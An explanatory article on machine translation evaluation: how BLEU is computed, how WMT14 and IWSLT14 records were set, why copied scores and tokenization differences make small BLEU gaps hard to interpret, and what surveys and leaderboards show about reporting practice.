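# State-of-the-art claims in machine translation: comparing small BLEU gaps across papers

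## The benchmarks, the BLEU score and the results table

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text between human languages. Most research systems of the past decade are neural networks that learn from large collections of sentences paired with human translations. Researchers compare two systems by running both on the same test sentences and scoring their translations. The usual score is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a system's word sequences match those of a human translation, called the reference. When a system scores higher than every earlier published system on a well-known test set, its authors usually claim a new state of the art.

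A state-of-the-art claim in machine translation often rests on one results table and a gap of a few tenths of a BLEU point. In *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced a translation network called DynamicConv. The best systems of the time mostly relied on self-attention, which lets every word in a sentence draw on every other word. DynamicConv instead used convolutions, which combine each word only with its neighbours. The English-to-German table lists six earlier systems with BLEU scores from 25.2 to 29.3, and DynamicConv at 29.7. The team reported a new state of the art, by 0.4 BLEU. How much that gap means depends on the test sentences, the steps that turn raw text into a score, how BLEU is calculated, and how much the earlier systems had in common with DynamicConv.

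### The two benchmarks

WMT14 is named after the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, where research groups translated the same news articles and compared results. It supplies about 4.5 million sentence pairs for training English to German and about 36 million for English to French. The test set, newstest2014, has about 3,000 news sentences, each with one reference translation, and exists in two versions for English and German. Researchers usually choose their settings on the previous year's test set, newstest2013, and keep newstest2014 for the final score.

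English to German became the more popular of the two pairs partly because its models trained faster. For *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), Britz, Goldie and colleagues used more than 250,000 GPU hours on several hundred training runs. They repeated a few of the experiments on English to French, found that the results closely tracked those for German, and dropped French because training took much longer. German also had a reputation as the harder test, since it has far less training data and its many word forms and long compounds are hard to cover with a fixed vocabulary. After a few years, researchers also chose it out of habit. MLPerf, a standard test of how fast computer systems train neural networks, adopted English to German and newstest2014 "as is common in translation research" (*MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019).

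IWSLT14 is much smaller. It consists of subtitles from TED and TEDx talks, released for the 2014 International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation, and papers mostly use it for German to English. The version people use comes from a later paper, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato and colleagues, 2015), which lowercased the text and removed sentences longer than 50 words, leaving about 153,000 training pairs. It held out another 6,969 pairs for validation and combined five of the workshop's development and test sets into a single test set of 6,750 pairs. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) used a similar set-up so that they could compare their scores with those of other papers that used it. They kept sentences of up to 175 words, which raised the training set to 160,000 pairs. A network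 for IWSLT14 trains on a single GPU, so even a group with little hardware can run enough experiments for a results table.

### From sentence pairs to a score

Papers on both benchmarks follow much the same pipeline. It begins with tokenization, which splits text into words and punctuation marks, usually with scripts from Moses, an open-source translation toolkit. A full stop at the end of a sentence becomes a separate token.

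A translation network can only read and write items from a fixed list, and no list holds every German compound. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) avoids this problem by building words from a vocabulary of subword pieces. It starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text into one new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as one piece and rare words as several. Britz and colleagues used 32,000 merges, which gave a vocabulary of about 37,000 pieces.

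*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a vocabulary of the same size, and its settings for the remaining steps became a template for later work. Training adjusts the network's weights, step by step, so that it gives high probability to each next piece of the reference translation. The smaller network trained for 100,000 steps and the larger one for 300,000. Each step used a batch of sentence pairs containing about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. During training the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The team averaged the last 5 checkpoints for the smaller network and the last 20 for the larger.

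The finished network outputs only probabilities for the next piece, so a separate procedure, beam search, assembles the sentence. It keeps the few most probable partial translations (four, in this case), extends each by one piece, keeps the best four again, and repeats until the sentences are complete. Each added piece multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search favours short sentences, and a setting called the length penalty corrects for that. A script then rejoins the pieces into words and compares the output with the references. For years that script was usually multi-bleu.perl, also from Moses.

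### The arithmetic of BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. In its usual form the definition is

BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ × (ln p1 + ln p2 + ln p3 + ln p4) ), with BP = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)).

Here p1 is the share of single tokens in the system's output that also occur in the reference for the same sentence, p2 is the share of two-token sequences, and so on up to p4. A sequence counts as a match at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise these shares by repeating a common word. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP, the brevity penalty, depends on c, the total length of the output, and r, the total length of the references. It equals 1 when c is at least r and falls below 1 when c is smaller. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct.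 Papers report the result multiplied by 100.

*Next-Concept Modeling* (2026), which presents a text-generation network, includes a sample translation of a German news sentence about consumer debt in Thailand. In the reference, the country "narrowly emerged from technical recession", while in the network's translation it "has just come out of a technical recession". Both versions have 22 tokens, counting punctuation, so BP is 1. The reference contains 16 of the translation's 22 tokens, 8 of its 21 two-token sequences, 4 of its 20 three-token sequences and 3 of its 19 four-token sequences. The geometric mean of those four shares is 0.306, which is the 30.6 printed beside the sample. The translation loses little more than the word "narrowly", yet it scores less than a third of the maximum. BLEU rises as the wording gets closer to one particular translator's choices, and a score around 30 is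 compatible with output that a reader would accept.

On a benchmark, the script pools the counts over the whole test set before it divides, so 3,000 sentences yield one score. If the four shares are 0.60, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.14 and BP is 1, their logarithms are −0.511, −1.079, −1.561 and −1.966. The average is −1.279, and its exponential is 0.278, so the system scores 27.8. Raising only the last share, from 0.14 to 0.145, brings the score to 28.1, a gain of about a quarter of a point before rounding. If the output contains 60,000 four-token sequences, that increase takes 300 extra matches, or one for every ten sentences. A small difference in length has a similar effect. Output that is 1 percent shorter than the references has a BP of 0.99, which lowers the first system's score from 27.8 to 27.5.

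So a gain of 0.3 BLEU can come from slightly better matches on long phrases, or only from sentence lengths that BLEU penalizes less. Post (2018) showed in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that it can also come from the scoring script, because the counts depend on how the script splits text into tokens.

### The record on English to German

In 2015, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, by Luong, Pham and Manning, claimed the record on WMT14 with a BLEU score of 23.0. The score came from an ensemble, which combined the predictions of eight separately trained networks.

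A year later Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported 24.61 for a single network, averaged over eight training runs. The best earlier systems in their table of single models scored 20.7 and 20.6, about 4 points lower. Their own ensemble of eight reached 26.30. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, then scored 25.16 with a convolutional network, averaged over three runs, and 26.43 with an ensemble. These scores were 0.55 above Google's single network and 0.13 above its ensemble. The 25.16 was not the highest reported score for a model outside an ensemble, since they also mentioned a single run by another group that scored 26.03, above their own best run of 25.39.

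Vaswani and colleagues published the Transformer, a self-attention network, one month later. Its smaller version scored 27.3, and its larger version scored 28.4, which was about 2 points above the best ensemble and more than 3 above the convolutional network's average.

After that the record rose by tenths of a point. Ahmed and colleagues reached 28.9 and Shaw and colleagues 29.2, both with modified Transformers. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reached 29.3. The paper is about speed, and its most striking result is a training time of 85 minutes on 128 GPUs, but its abstract also claims a new state of the art, which was 0.1 above the previous record. DynamicConv reached 29.7 in January 2019. These four gains total 1.3 points, less than the Transformer had gained in one step. The groups also used very different amounts of computation.

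The largest jump came from adding training data. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) used a German-to-English system to translate 226 million German news sentences that had no English translation. They then trained an English-to-German network on the resulting pairs along with the ordinary ones. It scored 35.0, against 29.2 for the best earlier system in their table that had used only public data. DeepL, a commercial service with private training data, scored 33.3.

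| Paper | System | BLEU on newstest2014 | Earlier score in the comparison | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues | recurrent network, mean of 8 runs | 24.61 | 20.7 | 3.9 |
| Gehring and colleagues | convolutional network, mean of 3 runs | 25.16 | 24.61 | 0.55 |
| Vaswani and colleagues | large Transformer | 28.4 | 26.4 (ensemble) | 2.0 |
| Ott and colleagues | large Transformer, faster training | 29.3 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
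| Edunov and colleagues (2018) | large Transformer, 226 million added sentences | 35.0 | 29.2 | 5.8 |
| Wu, Fan and colleagues | DynamicConv | 29.7 | 29.3 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are in order of date. The 35.0 was five months old when DynamicConv set its record of 29.7, but the DynamicConv table does not include it. The omission is defensible, since a comparison of network designs should not include a system trained on 226 million extra sentences. But the back-translation team had also reported 30.88 on newstest2014, again above 29.7, for its baseline. This was an ordinary large Transformer trained without the extra sentences, on the 5.2 million pairs that the team kept from the 2018 release of the WMT data. Whether DynamicConv held the record therefore depends on which training sets the reader allows.

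### The benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still report WMT14 scores, mostly in papers about something other than translation quality. In *EDWARD-NMT*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) designed a network that users can cut down to fit small devices without retraining. At full size, it scores 28.03 from English to German and 32.96 from German to English, against 27.53 and 31.48 for a large Transformer in the same table. Its English-to-German score is lower than the one Vaswani and colleagues reported nine years earlier, but the two are not directly comparable because Nguyen and colleagues trained each network on both directions at once and scored it with a different tool. They don't claim a record, but argue that their network matches or beats others while using fewer of its weights for each word.

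Work on diffusion language models, which write a whole text at once and then refine it in several rounds, uses the German-to-English direction. In *A Step in the Right Place*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the spacing of the refinement steps in a model that Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ELF*. With the new spacing, the model scored better on WMT14 in 16 steps than it had in its standard 64, and ran about 3.8 times as fast. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026), which is about a training algorithm, uses IWSLT14 in a similar way, with the customary preprocessing and results averaged over five runs.

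An old, familiar test is convenient for these purposes, and it matters little that better translation systems exist. But some groups have moved to later data. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026) uses 34 million sentences from the 2019 workshop for training and the 2018 and 2019 test sets for evaluation.

### Best system or better method

Readers use a results table to judge which finished system scores higher and whether the new method caused the gain. Comparing finished systems only requires scoring both outputs in the same way on the same sentences, however the systems were built. Showing that the method caused the gain requires a baseline, a system that lacks the new method but is otherwise the same, including its data, vocabulary, training and decoding. A table of scores from earlier papers seldom contains such a baseline.

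Ott and colleagues raised the score of the large Transformer described by Vaswani and colleagues from 28.4 to 29.3 without changing its architecture. They trained it with lower-precision arithmetic, a higher learning rate, and batches of about 400,000 tokens instead of 25,000. Shaw and colleagues had modified the architecture and reached 29.2, and a reader who compared that with the published 28.4 would have credited the modification with a gain of 0.8. The modification may well have helped, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, because better training alone raised the unmodified network's score by 0.9.

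In a 2017 paper, Edunov, Ott and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on IWSLT14 to test whether it helps to train a network on scores for whole sentences and not only on one token at a time. Their best whole-sentence method reached 32.84 BLEU, 3.7 points above the best published result of 29.16. Their own baseline, trained token by token, already scored 32.23, so the method accounted for 0.61 points of that lead and the stronger baseline for the other 3.1. When they added the same method to a much weaker baseline, rebuilt from an older paper and scoring 23.93, the gain was 2.75 points. Even in a controlled comparison, then, the size of a method's effect depends on the baseline as much as on the method, and large gains over weak baselines may shrink on strong ones.

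DynamicConv's record of 29.7 has the same problem. Wu, Fan and colleagues also published a comparison on newstest2013 in which they trained every network themselves, three times each. DynamicConv and their self-attention baseline both averaged 26.9. Vaswani and colleagues had reported 26.4 on that set, so the baseline beat the published Transformer by the same half point as DynamicConv. This doesn't weaken the paper's main argument that a network can translate well without self-attention, since a tie is enough to support it, and DynamicConv also ran about 20 percent faster. But the 0.4 lead on newstest2014 is poor evidence that convolutions translate better than self-attention. The IWSLT14 result is better evidence because both networks came from the same team and the same pipeline, and DynamicConv scored 35.2 against 34.4 for self-attention.

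## How scores are copied from paper to paper

Authors fill some rows of a results table by training a system and scoring its translations, and they usually copy the scores in the other rows from earlier papers. When Wu, Fan and colleagues compared DynamicConv with six earlier systems on English-to-German translation, they trained only their own networks and took the other scores from the papers that had introduced those systems.

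A copied score usually comes without the translations behind it, so nobody can rescore them with another tool or run a significance test on the gap. The usual tests need both systems' output on the same sentences. Copying also obscures how the score was obtained. Gehring and colleagues' 25.16 was an average over three training runs, but the DynamicConv table lists it as 25.2 in the same column as scores from single runs.

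### A survey of 769 papers

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, measured how often papers copy scores from earlier papers. They searched the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its sister organisations for titles containing "MT" or "translation". They kept the 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared the quality of at least two systems, and answered six questions about each.

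| Question about each paper | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which automatic metrics did it use? | 98.8% used BLEU. 74.3% used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation (82.1% in 2019–2020) |
| Did people judge the overall quality of the translations? | Rarely |
| Did it test whether score differences were statistically significant? | 65.0% in 2011, the highest year, with a sharp fall after 2016 |
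| Did it rely on comparisons with copied scores? | Rarely before 2015, nearly 40% in 2019–2020 |
| Did it use SacreBLEU? | A growing minority since 2018 |
| If it copied scores, did all the systems use exactly the same preprocessed data? | 38.5% of all papers in 2019–2020 compared systems with differing data |

Post released the scoring tool SacreBLEU in 2018 so that researchers would all compute BLEU in the same way. It prints a signature, a short string that records the settings, and two scores with the same signature are comparable. In their survey, Marie and colleagues found that authors often left the signature out, or compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) gives rough figures from the same survey, with human judgement confirming score gains in less than 10 percent of papers and significance testing used in less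 than 30 percent in recent years.

The table shows that just under 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores, and 38.5 percent compared systems with differing data. Marie and colleagues checked the data only where a paper had copied scores, so nearly every paper that copied a score compared systems whose data differed. They counted even a different tokenizer, subword vocabulary or rule for dropping long sentences as a difference, and some of these may have had little effect. But their experiments showed that such routine choices can change BLEU by more than the gains many papers claim. They left out doubtful cases and papers intended to study the effect of data, so they regard 38.5 percent as a lower bound.

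Libovický (2021) objected in *Machine Translation Weekly 85* that the annotators read only the papers, while many authors also publish training scripts that contain the missing details. The scripts might show that two systems had more in common than their papers suggest, or they might reveal differences that neither paper mentions, so it isn't clear whether checking them would raise or lower the count.

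In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4 percent) relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied at least some of their scores, did not use SacreBLEU, and compared systems that used different data. A reader of these papers has almost no way to tell what caused a gap of a few tenths of a BLEU point.

Copying also helps explain why researchers kept using BLEU, because a new score can be compared with a copied one only if both use the same metric. Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics proposed during the decade, 89 percent of which never appeared in an ACL-family translation paper other than the one that proposed them. They suspected that researchers stayed with BLEU partly to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

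Libovický suggested another reason why evaluation became looser. The first influential papers on neural translation were only meant to show that a new kind of network worked at all. Later ones, including the paper that introduced the Transformer, reported gains so large that nobody doubted them. None of these papers needed a careful evaluation, and other researchers may have copied their style when reporting much smaller gains. This is conjecture, but it fits the timing, since significance testing declined just as neural networks took over. Gains on English to German were also large at first and small later.

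### What the survey covers, and the guideline

A "yes" in the survey means the answer was true of at least one comparison in the paper. A paper counts as copying even if its main evidence is a controlled experiment and only one of its conclusions relies on a score from an earlier paper. It also counts as using SacreBLEU if the authors scored even one system with it.

The survey's choice of conferences matters more for state-of-the-art claims, because it leaves out the machine learning conferences where Vaswani and colleagues, Gehring and colleagues, and Wu, Fan and colleagues published their record-setting systems. The survey therefore describes ordinary translation papers better than it describes the papers that set records on WMT14. Marie and colleagues planned to extend it to machine learning conferences. They also noted that authors were using stronger baselines than at the start of the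 decade, an improvement that their six questions do not capture.

Their guideline for papers that rely on automatic metrics has four points:

1. Do not rely on BLEU alone. Add a metric that agrees better with human judgement, or a human evaluation, or use one of these instead.
2. Test the difference between two scores for statistical significance, however large it is.
3. Do not compare copied scores. If there is no alternative, compare only scores that a standard tool computed in exactly the same way, and give everything that others need to reproduce them.
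4. To show that a method is better, compare systems that use exactly the same preprocessed data for training, validation and testing, unless the method itself depends on particular data.

A paper earns one point for each of these criteria it meets, up to four. A paper that copies scores can still earn the third point if a tool such as SacreBLEU makes all the compared scores comparable. Papers that make no claim about a method independent of its data earn the fourth automatically. Marie and colleagues scored all 769 papers and found that the yearly average fell over the decade, though Libovický noted a rise in the final year, when the debate about metrics had revived.

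A result that scores four points can still be unsound, because the method does not check how many times researchers trained each system or whether they tuned the baseline as carefully as their own network. Marie and colleagues promised only that evaluation would be better, not flawless.

### Counts since 2020

Later surveys are narrower. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, looked at papers with "machine translation" in the title at two 2021 conferences, ACL and its North American counterpart, NAACL. Of these papers, 68 percent used BLEU alone. Only 5 percent used recent metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations.

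In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) inspected 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 from ACL and EMNLP, another large conference in the field. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them, the same share as in the earlier survey, and COMET in 10.4 percent. At least 40 papers (about 12 percent) used bootstrap tests, which randomly resample the test sentences to estimate whether a gap is likely to be due to chance.

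Human evaluation has become more common. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 ACL-family conferences and found that 55, about two thirds, reported no human evaluation. Among surveyed papers from 2010 to 2020, more than 90 percent reported none. The two surveys chose their papers differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a difference this large probably reflects a real change.

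Copying scores is also risky with newer metrics such as COMET, a family of models that each give different scores. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that cited COMET and had an easily accessible PDF. Of these, 50 (12 percent) reported COMET scores without naming the model. Scores can still vary when the model is named. The same COMET model gave the same English-to-German translations 0.837 with current software and 0.796 with an outdated version. Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a tool that prints a signature for COMET scores, much as SacreBLEU does for BLEU.

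None of these later surveys counted copied scores, so they don't show whether copying has become more or less common since 2020.

### The case for copying

Authors have reasonable motives for copying scores. The most obvious is to avoid the time and computing needed to rerun rival systems. Training one large Transformer took days on several GPUs in 2017, and a table with six rivals would need at least six such runs, plus the work of getting other people's code to run. Sometimes no code is available. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) tracks accepted papers at five large conferences on machine learning and computer vision. The share with public code had risen for several years but fell at all five in 2025.

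Copying a rival system's published score can also be fairer than rerunning the system. A system's designers usually know best how to train it, and they want it to do well. A competitor who reruns it has less experience with it and benefits if it scores badly. Evidence from another field suggests that weak baselines are common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collects published results on networks that learn from graphs, such as sets of linked web pages. A frequent baseline is the multilayer perceptron, a simple network that ignores the links. In 57.3 percent of the papers that report results on a dataset called Cornell, no other type of method beats the best known score for this baseline. That score is the highest of many attempts, so luck probably inflates it. Still, a published record protects readers against a carelessly trained baseline.

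Reviewers add to the pressure to report familiar scores, and an author who leaves them out may have trouble getting a paper accepted. Marie and colleagues cite a review from the 2017 ACL conference whose author was "rather suspicious" because a paper gave scores from METEOR, another automatic metric, but none from BLEU.

Authors can report a BLEU score computed the way earlier papers did alongside one that follows current practice. The blog post *Comparing to previous work* describes a dispute over a paper that computed BLEU only on text its authors had tokenized themselves. A reviewer objected, and the authors answered that earlier papers had done the same. The post argues that they were free to include that score but had no reason to report it alone. It acknowledges that rebuilding an earlier system can take enormous effort. Where rebuilding is impossible, it accepts a second evaluation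 using the earlier method, provided that the main evaluation follows current practice.

Reporting both the published score and a rerun also addresses the worry about careless reruns. If a table gives 28.4 as a rival's published score and 27.4 as the authors' own rerun, readers can see that something in the training or scoring differs, and will distrust a claimed half-point gain over the rerun. The objection that reruns take too much work is also weaker, because authors need only one good baseline of their own to show that a method caused a gain, not reruns of all six rivals. The published scores can stay in the table as a rough guide to whether that baseline is strong.

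### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards made copying scores routine. The best known, Papers with Code, started in 2018 as a community project that linked machine learning papers to their code. The site ranked systems for each combination of task, dataset and metric, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Anyone could look up the top WMT14 score that a new system had to beat. Coursera, the online course provider, puts the site's size at more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The site also had software that extracted scores from the tables in papers, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026).

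The ranking for WMT14 German to English survives in a community copy, Papers With Code 2's *Machine Translation on WMT2014 German-English*. Its top three systems are Bi-SimCut at 35.15, BiBERT at 34.94 and SimCut at 34.86, separated by gaps of only 0.21 and 0.08. Each row lists the score, the paper, its date, a link to code and whether the system used extra training data, but not the scoring tool or how the text was tokenized. BiBERT is marked "no" for extra data, although it is a language model pretrained on large amounts of additional German and English text. A reader who trusted that entry would attribute the gap between BiBERT and SimCut to a difference in method.

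Careful curation only partly solves this. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* uses automatic checks and manual exclusions, but still warns that a single ranking may mix results from different evaluation procedures. It notes that even people find it hard to decide whether two results are compatible.

Meta, which had bought Papers with Code, shut it down without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, and the site's address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coursera reports that the data remain public, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* reports that the old benchmark tables and leaderboards cannot be fully recovered. The German-to-English table shows that at least part of the archive is still usable. In June 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, posting as nielz_r, announced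 a replacement in *Reviving Papers with Code*. AI agents read papers and build the rankings, and at the time of the post he was checking the results himself. This makes copying even faster, and the usefulness of the rankings will depend on whether the agents also record how each team computed its score.

A leaderboard can avoid copied scores if it stores translations. Kasai and colleagues built one for two language pairs from the 2020 WMT shared task, English to German and Chinese to English. Developers submit their system's output, and the site scores every submission with the same set of metrics. Anyone can download the old translations, so when a better metric appears, researchers can use it to rank old and new systems alike. The team thought researchers kept using BLEU because they valued a consistent measure over many years, and stored output offers that consistency without tying the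 field to one metric.

### What a state-of-the-art claim implies

Rankings encourage researchers to claim state-of-the-art results. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that chasing state-of-the-art numbers crowds out cooperation between rivals and work across disciplines, and feeds unrealistic expectations of AI. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, asks whether the scores support the claims. Oh found that 32.7 percent of ACL abstracts mentioned the state of the art in 2021 and 19.7 percent in 2025, although the number of such abstracts rose from 232 to 335 because the conference grew. Oh counted them by keyword search, so the figures include some abstracts that mention the state of the art without claiming it.

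Oh argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best average score. They may also expect that the lead is large enough to matter, that the system wins on most tasks, and that its rank does not hang on one or two of them. Oh turned these three expectations into tests for any pair of systems on a benchmark with several tasks:

- **Size of the lead.** The average difference between the two systems, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, must exceed 0.2.
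- **Consistency.** The leading system must win on more than 60 percent of the tasks.
- **Stability.** Reversing the order must require the removal of more than 20 percent of the tasks.

Suppose system A beats system B by 10 points on one task out of ten and loses by half a point on each of the other nine. A ranks first because its average is 0.55 points higher, but it fails all three tests: it wins on only 10 percent of the tasks, it falls behind B without the task it won, and its standardized lead is only about 0.17, since the standard deviation of the differences is about 3.3.

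Oh applied the tests to ten public benchmarks covering language models, speech recognition, images, video, tables and time series. For each benchmark, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 systems, or among 14 for the time-series data. Of the 1,702 pairs, 891, or 52 percent, failed at least one test. The failure rate ranged from 39 percent on a set of exam questions for language models to 75 percent on time-series forecasting. On the exam questions, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to the record are made. The top two models' scores differed by 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

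A pair counts as failing if it misses any one of the three thresholds, which raises the failure rate. Oh varied each threshold in turn, and the rate on the exam questions stayed above 30 percent. Using fewer or more of the 57 exam subjects also made little difference, so larger benchmarks would not necessarily fix the problem. Another objection is that people choosing a system often care only about its average. Oh agrees that the average helps them choose, but denies that it justifies claiming that a system is generally better.

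None of the ten benchmarks tests translation, and the analysis does not extend to benchmarks with a single task. A WMT14 result for one language pair is a single BLEU score, so wins cannot be counted across tasks. The argument about wording still applies. Oh notes that results on only two or three datasets support a limited claim, and recommends phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when the evidence supports nothing broader.

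*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes increasingly strong claims about a system. The weakest is that its output obtained a certain score. The next is that it beat specified baselines under matched conditions, and a stronger one is that the new idea caused the gain. On this view, a leaderboard normally supports at most the first two. A table of copied scores often supports only the first, because nobody has matched the conditions.

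Oh doubts that individual authors will change their wording, because bold claims help a paper and reviewers keep asking for comparisons with the latest record. Oh proposes that conferences add the question to their reviewing forms and submission checklists, as medical journals did when they adopted a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials.

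## How the same translations get different BLEU scores

BLEU depends on how the text was split into tokens as well as on the translations, so an author can copy a score correctly and still make a meaningless comparison. Post explains that tokenized and detokenized BLEU both require splitting the output and the reference, and that they differ in whether the researchers or the scoring tool does it. The names wrongly suggest that one kind of scoring skips tokenization. For tokenized BLEU, researchers run a tokenizer of their choice and give the result to a script such as multi-bleu.perl, which treats each string between spaces as a token. For detokenized BLEU, they supply ordinary text and the scoring tool applies its own tokenization rules.

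When authors process the reference themselves, they change the word sequences that a system has to match, so the same translations get a different score.

### One hyphenated word

The 2017 WMT test set includes the headline "28-Year-Old Chef Found Dead at San Francisco Mall". SacreBLEU's documentation shows the German reference translation, "28-jähriger Koch in San Francisco Mall tot aufgefunden". Suppose a system writes "28-jähriger Küchenchef tot in San Francisco Mall gefunden", which means the same.

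In its ordinary setting, the Moses tokenizer leaves "28-jähriger" in one piece. The official WMT scoring script, mteval-v13a, separates a hyphen from a digit before it, as the Python version of its rules at Hugging Face shows. The word becomes three tokens: "28", the hyphen and "jähriger". These are the matches in each case:

| Length of sequence | Matches with the word whole | Matches with the word split |
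|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 tokens | 3 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| 3 tokens | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 tokens | 1 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| BLEU for the sentence | 38.3 | 39.3 |

The output is as long as the reference in both cases, so the brevity penalty doesn't affect either score. The sentence gains a point because the system now gets credit for the sequences inside a word that it had already translated correctly.

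Splitting can also lower a score. If the system had copied the reference except for writing "Küchenchef" instead of "Koch", splitting the hyphenated word would lower its score from 70.7 to 65.8. The wrong word keeps two of the five four-token sequences from matching when the hyphenated word is whole, and four of seven when it is split. The effect of a tokenizer therefore depends on where a system's errors fall, so no fixed correction converts one kind of BLEU into the other.

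### One system, several scores

Post measured the effect on whole test sets. He took the output of the system listed as online-B in the 2017 WMT evaluation and processed that output and the references in several ways.

| Processing of output and reference | German to English | German to English, ignoring case | English to German | English to German, ignoring case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses tokenizer | 31.2 | 32.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
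| Moses tokenizer and compound splitting | 31.7 | 32.9 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| Official WMT script | 33.0 | 34.2 | 26.6 | 27.2 |

Compound splitting separates every hyphenated word, so "rich-text" becomes three tokens. The official script keeps that word as one token because no digit precedes the hyphen. From German to English, tokenization changes the score by up to 1.8 points, and ignoring case raises the total spread to 3.0. Over the twelve translation directions that Post tested, tokenization alone changed the score by about one point on average, more than twice DynamicConv's 0.4-point lead on WMT14. The official script doesn't always give the highest score. From English to Russian, it gave 32.0, while the Moses tokenizer gave 33.3.

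Older systems had small vocabularies and replaced rare words with a single placeholder for unknown words. Post also simulated what happens when a researcher's pipeline does the same to the reference. Every placeholder in the output can then match one in the reference, which raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post admits that an early version of his own workflow made a milder version of this mistake by preprocessing the reference, which shifted his scores by half a point.

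Marie and colleagues repeated the exercise with two strong systems from the 2020 WMT evaluation, Volctrans for Chinese to English and Tohoku-AIP-NTT for Japanese to English. They applied common processing steps to the output and references, then scored each version with SacreBLEU.

| Processing of output and reference | Volctrans, Chinese to English | Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|
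| None | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Lowercased | 38.2 | 26.9 |
| Punctuation normalized | 37.8 | 25.5 |
| Tokenized | 37.1 | 26.7 |
| Tokenized, punctuation normalized | 38.5 | 26.8 |
| The same with aggressive tokenization | 39.5 | 27.8 |

Aggressive tokenization raised the Chinese-to-English score by as much as 2.9 points. On the same test set, the top five systems' official BLEU scores ranged from 35.9 to 36.9. Any of those five teams could have appeared to win by a wide margin if it had tokenized its text this way and compared the result with its rivals' official scores. Normalizing punctuation, which replaces typographic variants of quotation marks and similar characters with standard ones, added 1.2 points for Volctrans and nothing for the Japanese-to-English system.

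Marie and colleagues also computed chrF, which compares sequences of characters and so depends much less on where words are split. The most aggressive processing raised Volctrans's chrF only from 0.653 to 0.659, although lowercasing raised it to 0.664.

According to the blog post *Computing and reporting BLEU scores*, a linguistically better tokenizer doesn't necessarily bring BLEU closer to human judgement, and a private tokenizer makes the score useless to everyone else. The post compares evaluation to an end user, who would never see the tokenized text inside a system. It accepts that authors can use their own tokenizer to compare their own models with each other, which is sound as long as those scores are never compared with scores copied from other papers. In an example from a university course, the tokenized score was about 3 points higher than the correct detokenized score.

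### The scripts behind the WMT14 records

Readers could allow for these differences if papers described their scoring. Post tried to establish how seven much-cited papers had computed BLEU. One, by Chiang, dates from 2005, before neural translation. Three describe the early neural systems of Bahdanau, Jean and Luong and their colleagues. The other three are the 2016 paper by Wu, Schuster and colleagues on Google's system, a paper by Gehring and colleagues on convolutional networks, and the later Transformer paper.

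| Paper | How it computed BLEU, as far as Post could tell |
|---|---|
| Chiang (2005) | Official script's tokenization, ignoring case |
| Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) | Unclear |
| Luong and colleagues (2015), on rare words | Unclear whether with their own or the official tokenization |
| Jean and colleagues (2015) | Their own tokenization |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) | Their own tokenization, unclear whether case counted |
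| Vaswani and colleagues (2017) | Their own tokenization, unclear whether case counted |
| Gehring and colleagues (2017) | Both their own and the official tokenization |

Four of the seven remain unclear in some respect. Another paper by Luong and colleagues, which set the WMT14 record of 23.0 in 2015, used compound splitting without mentioning it. Post learned this only from the project's website.

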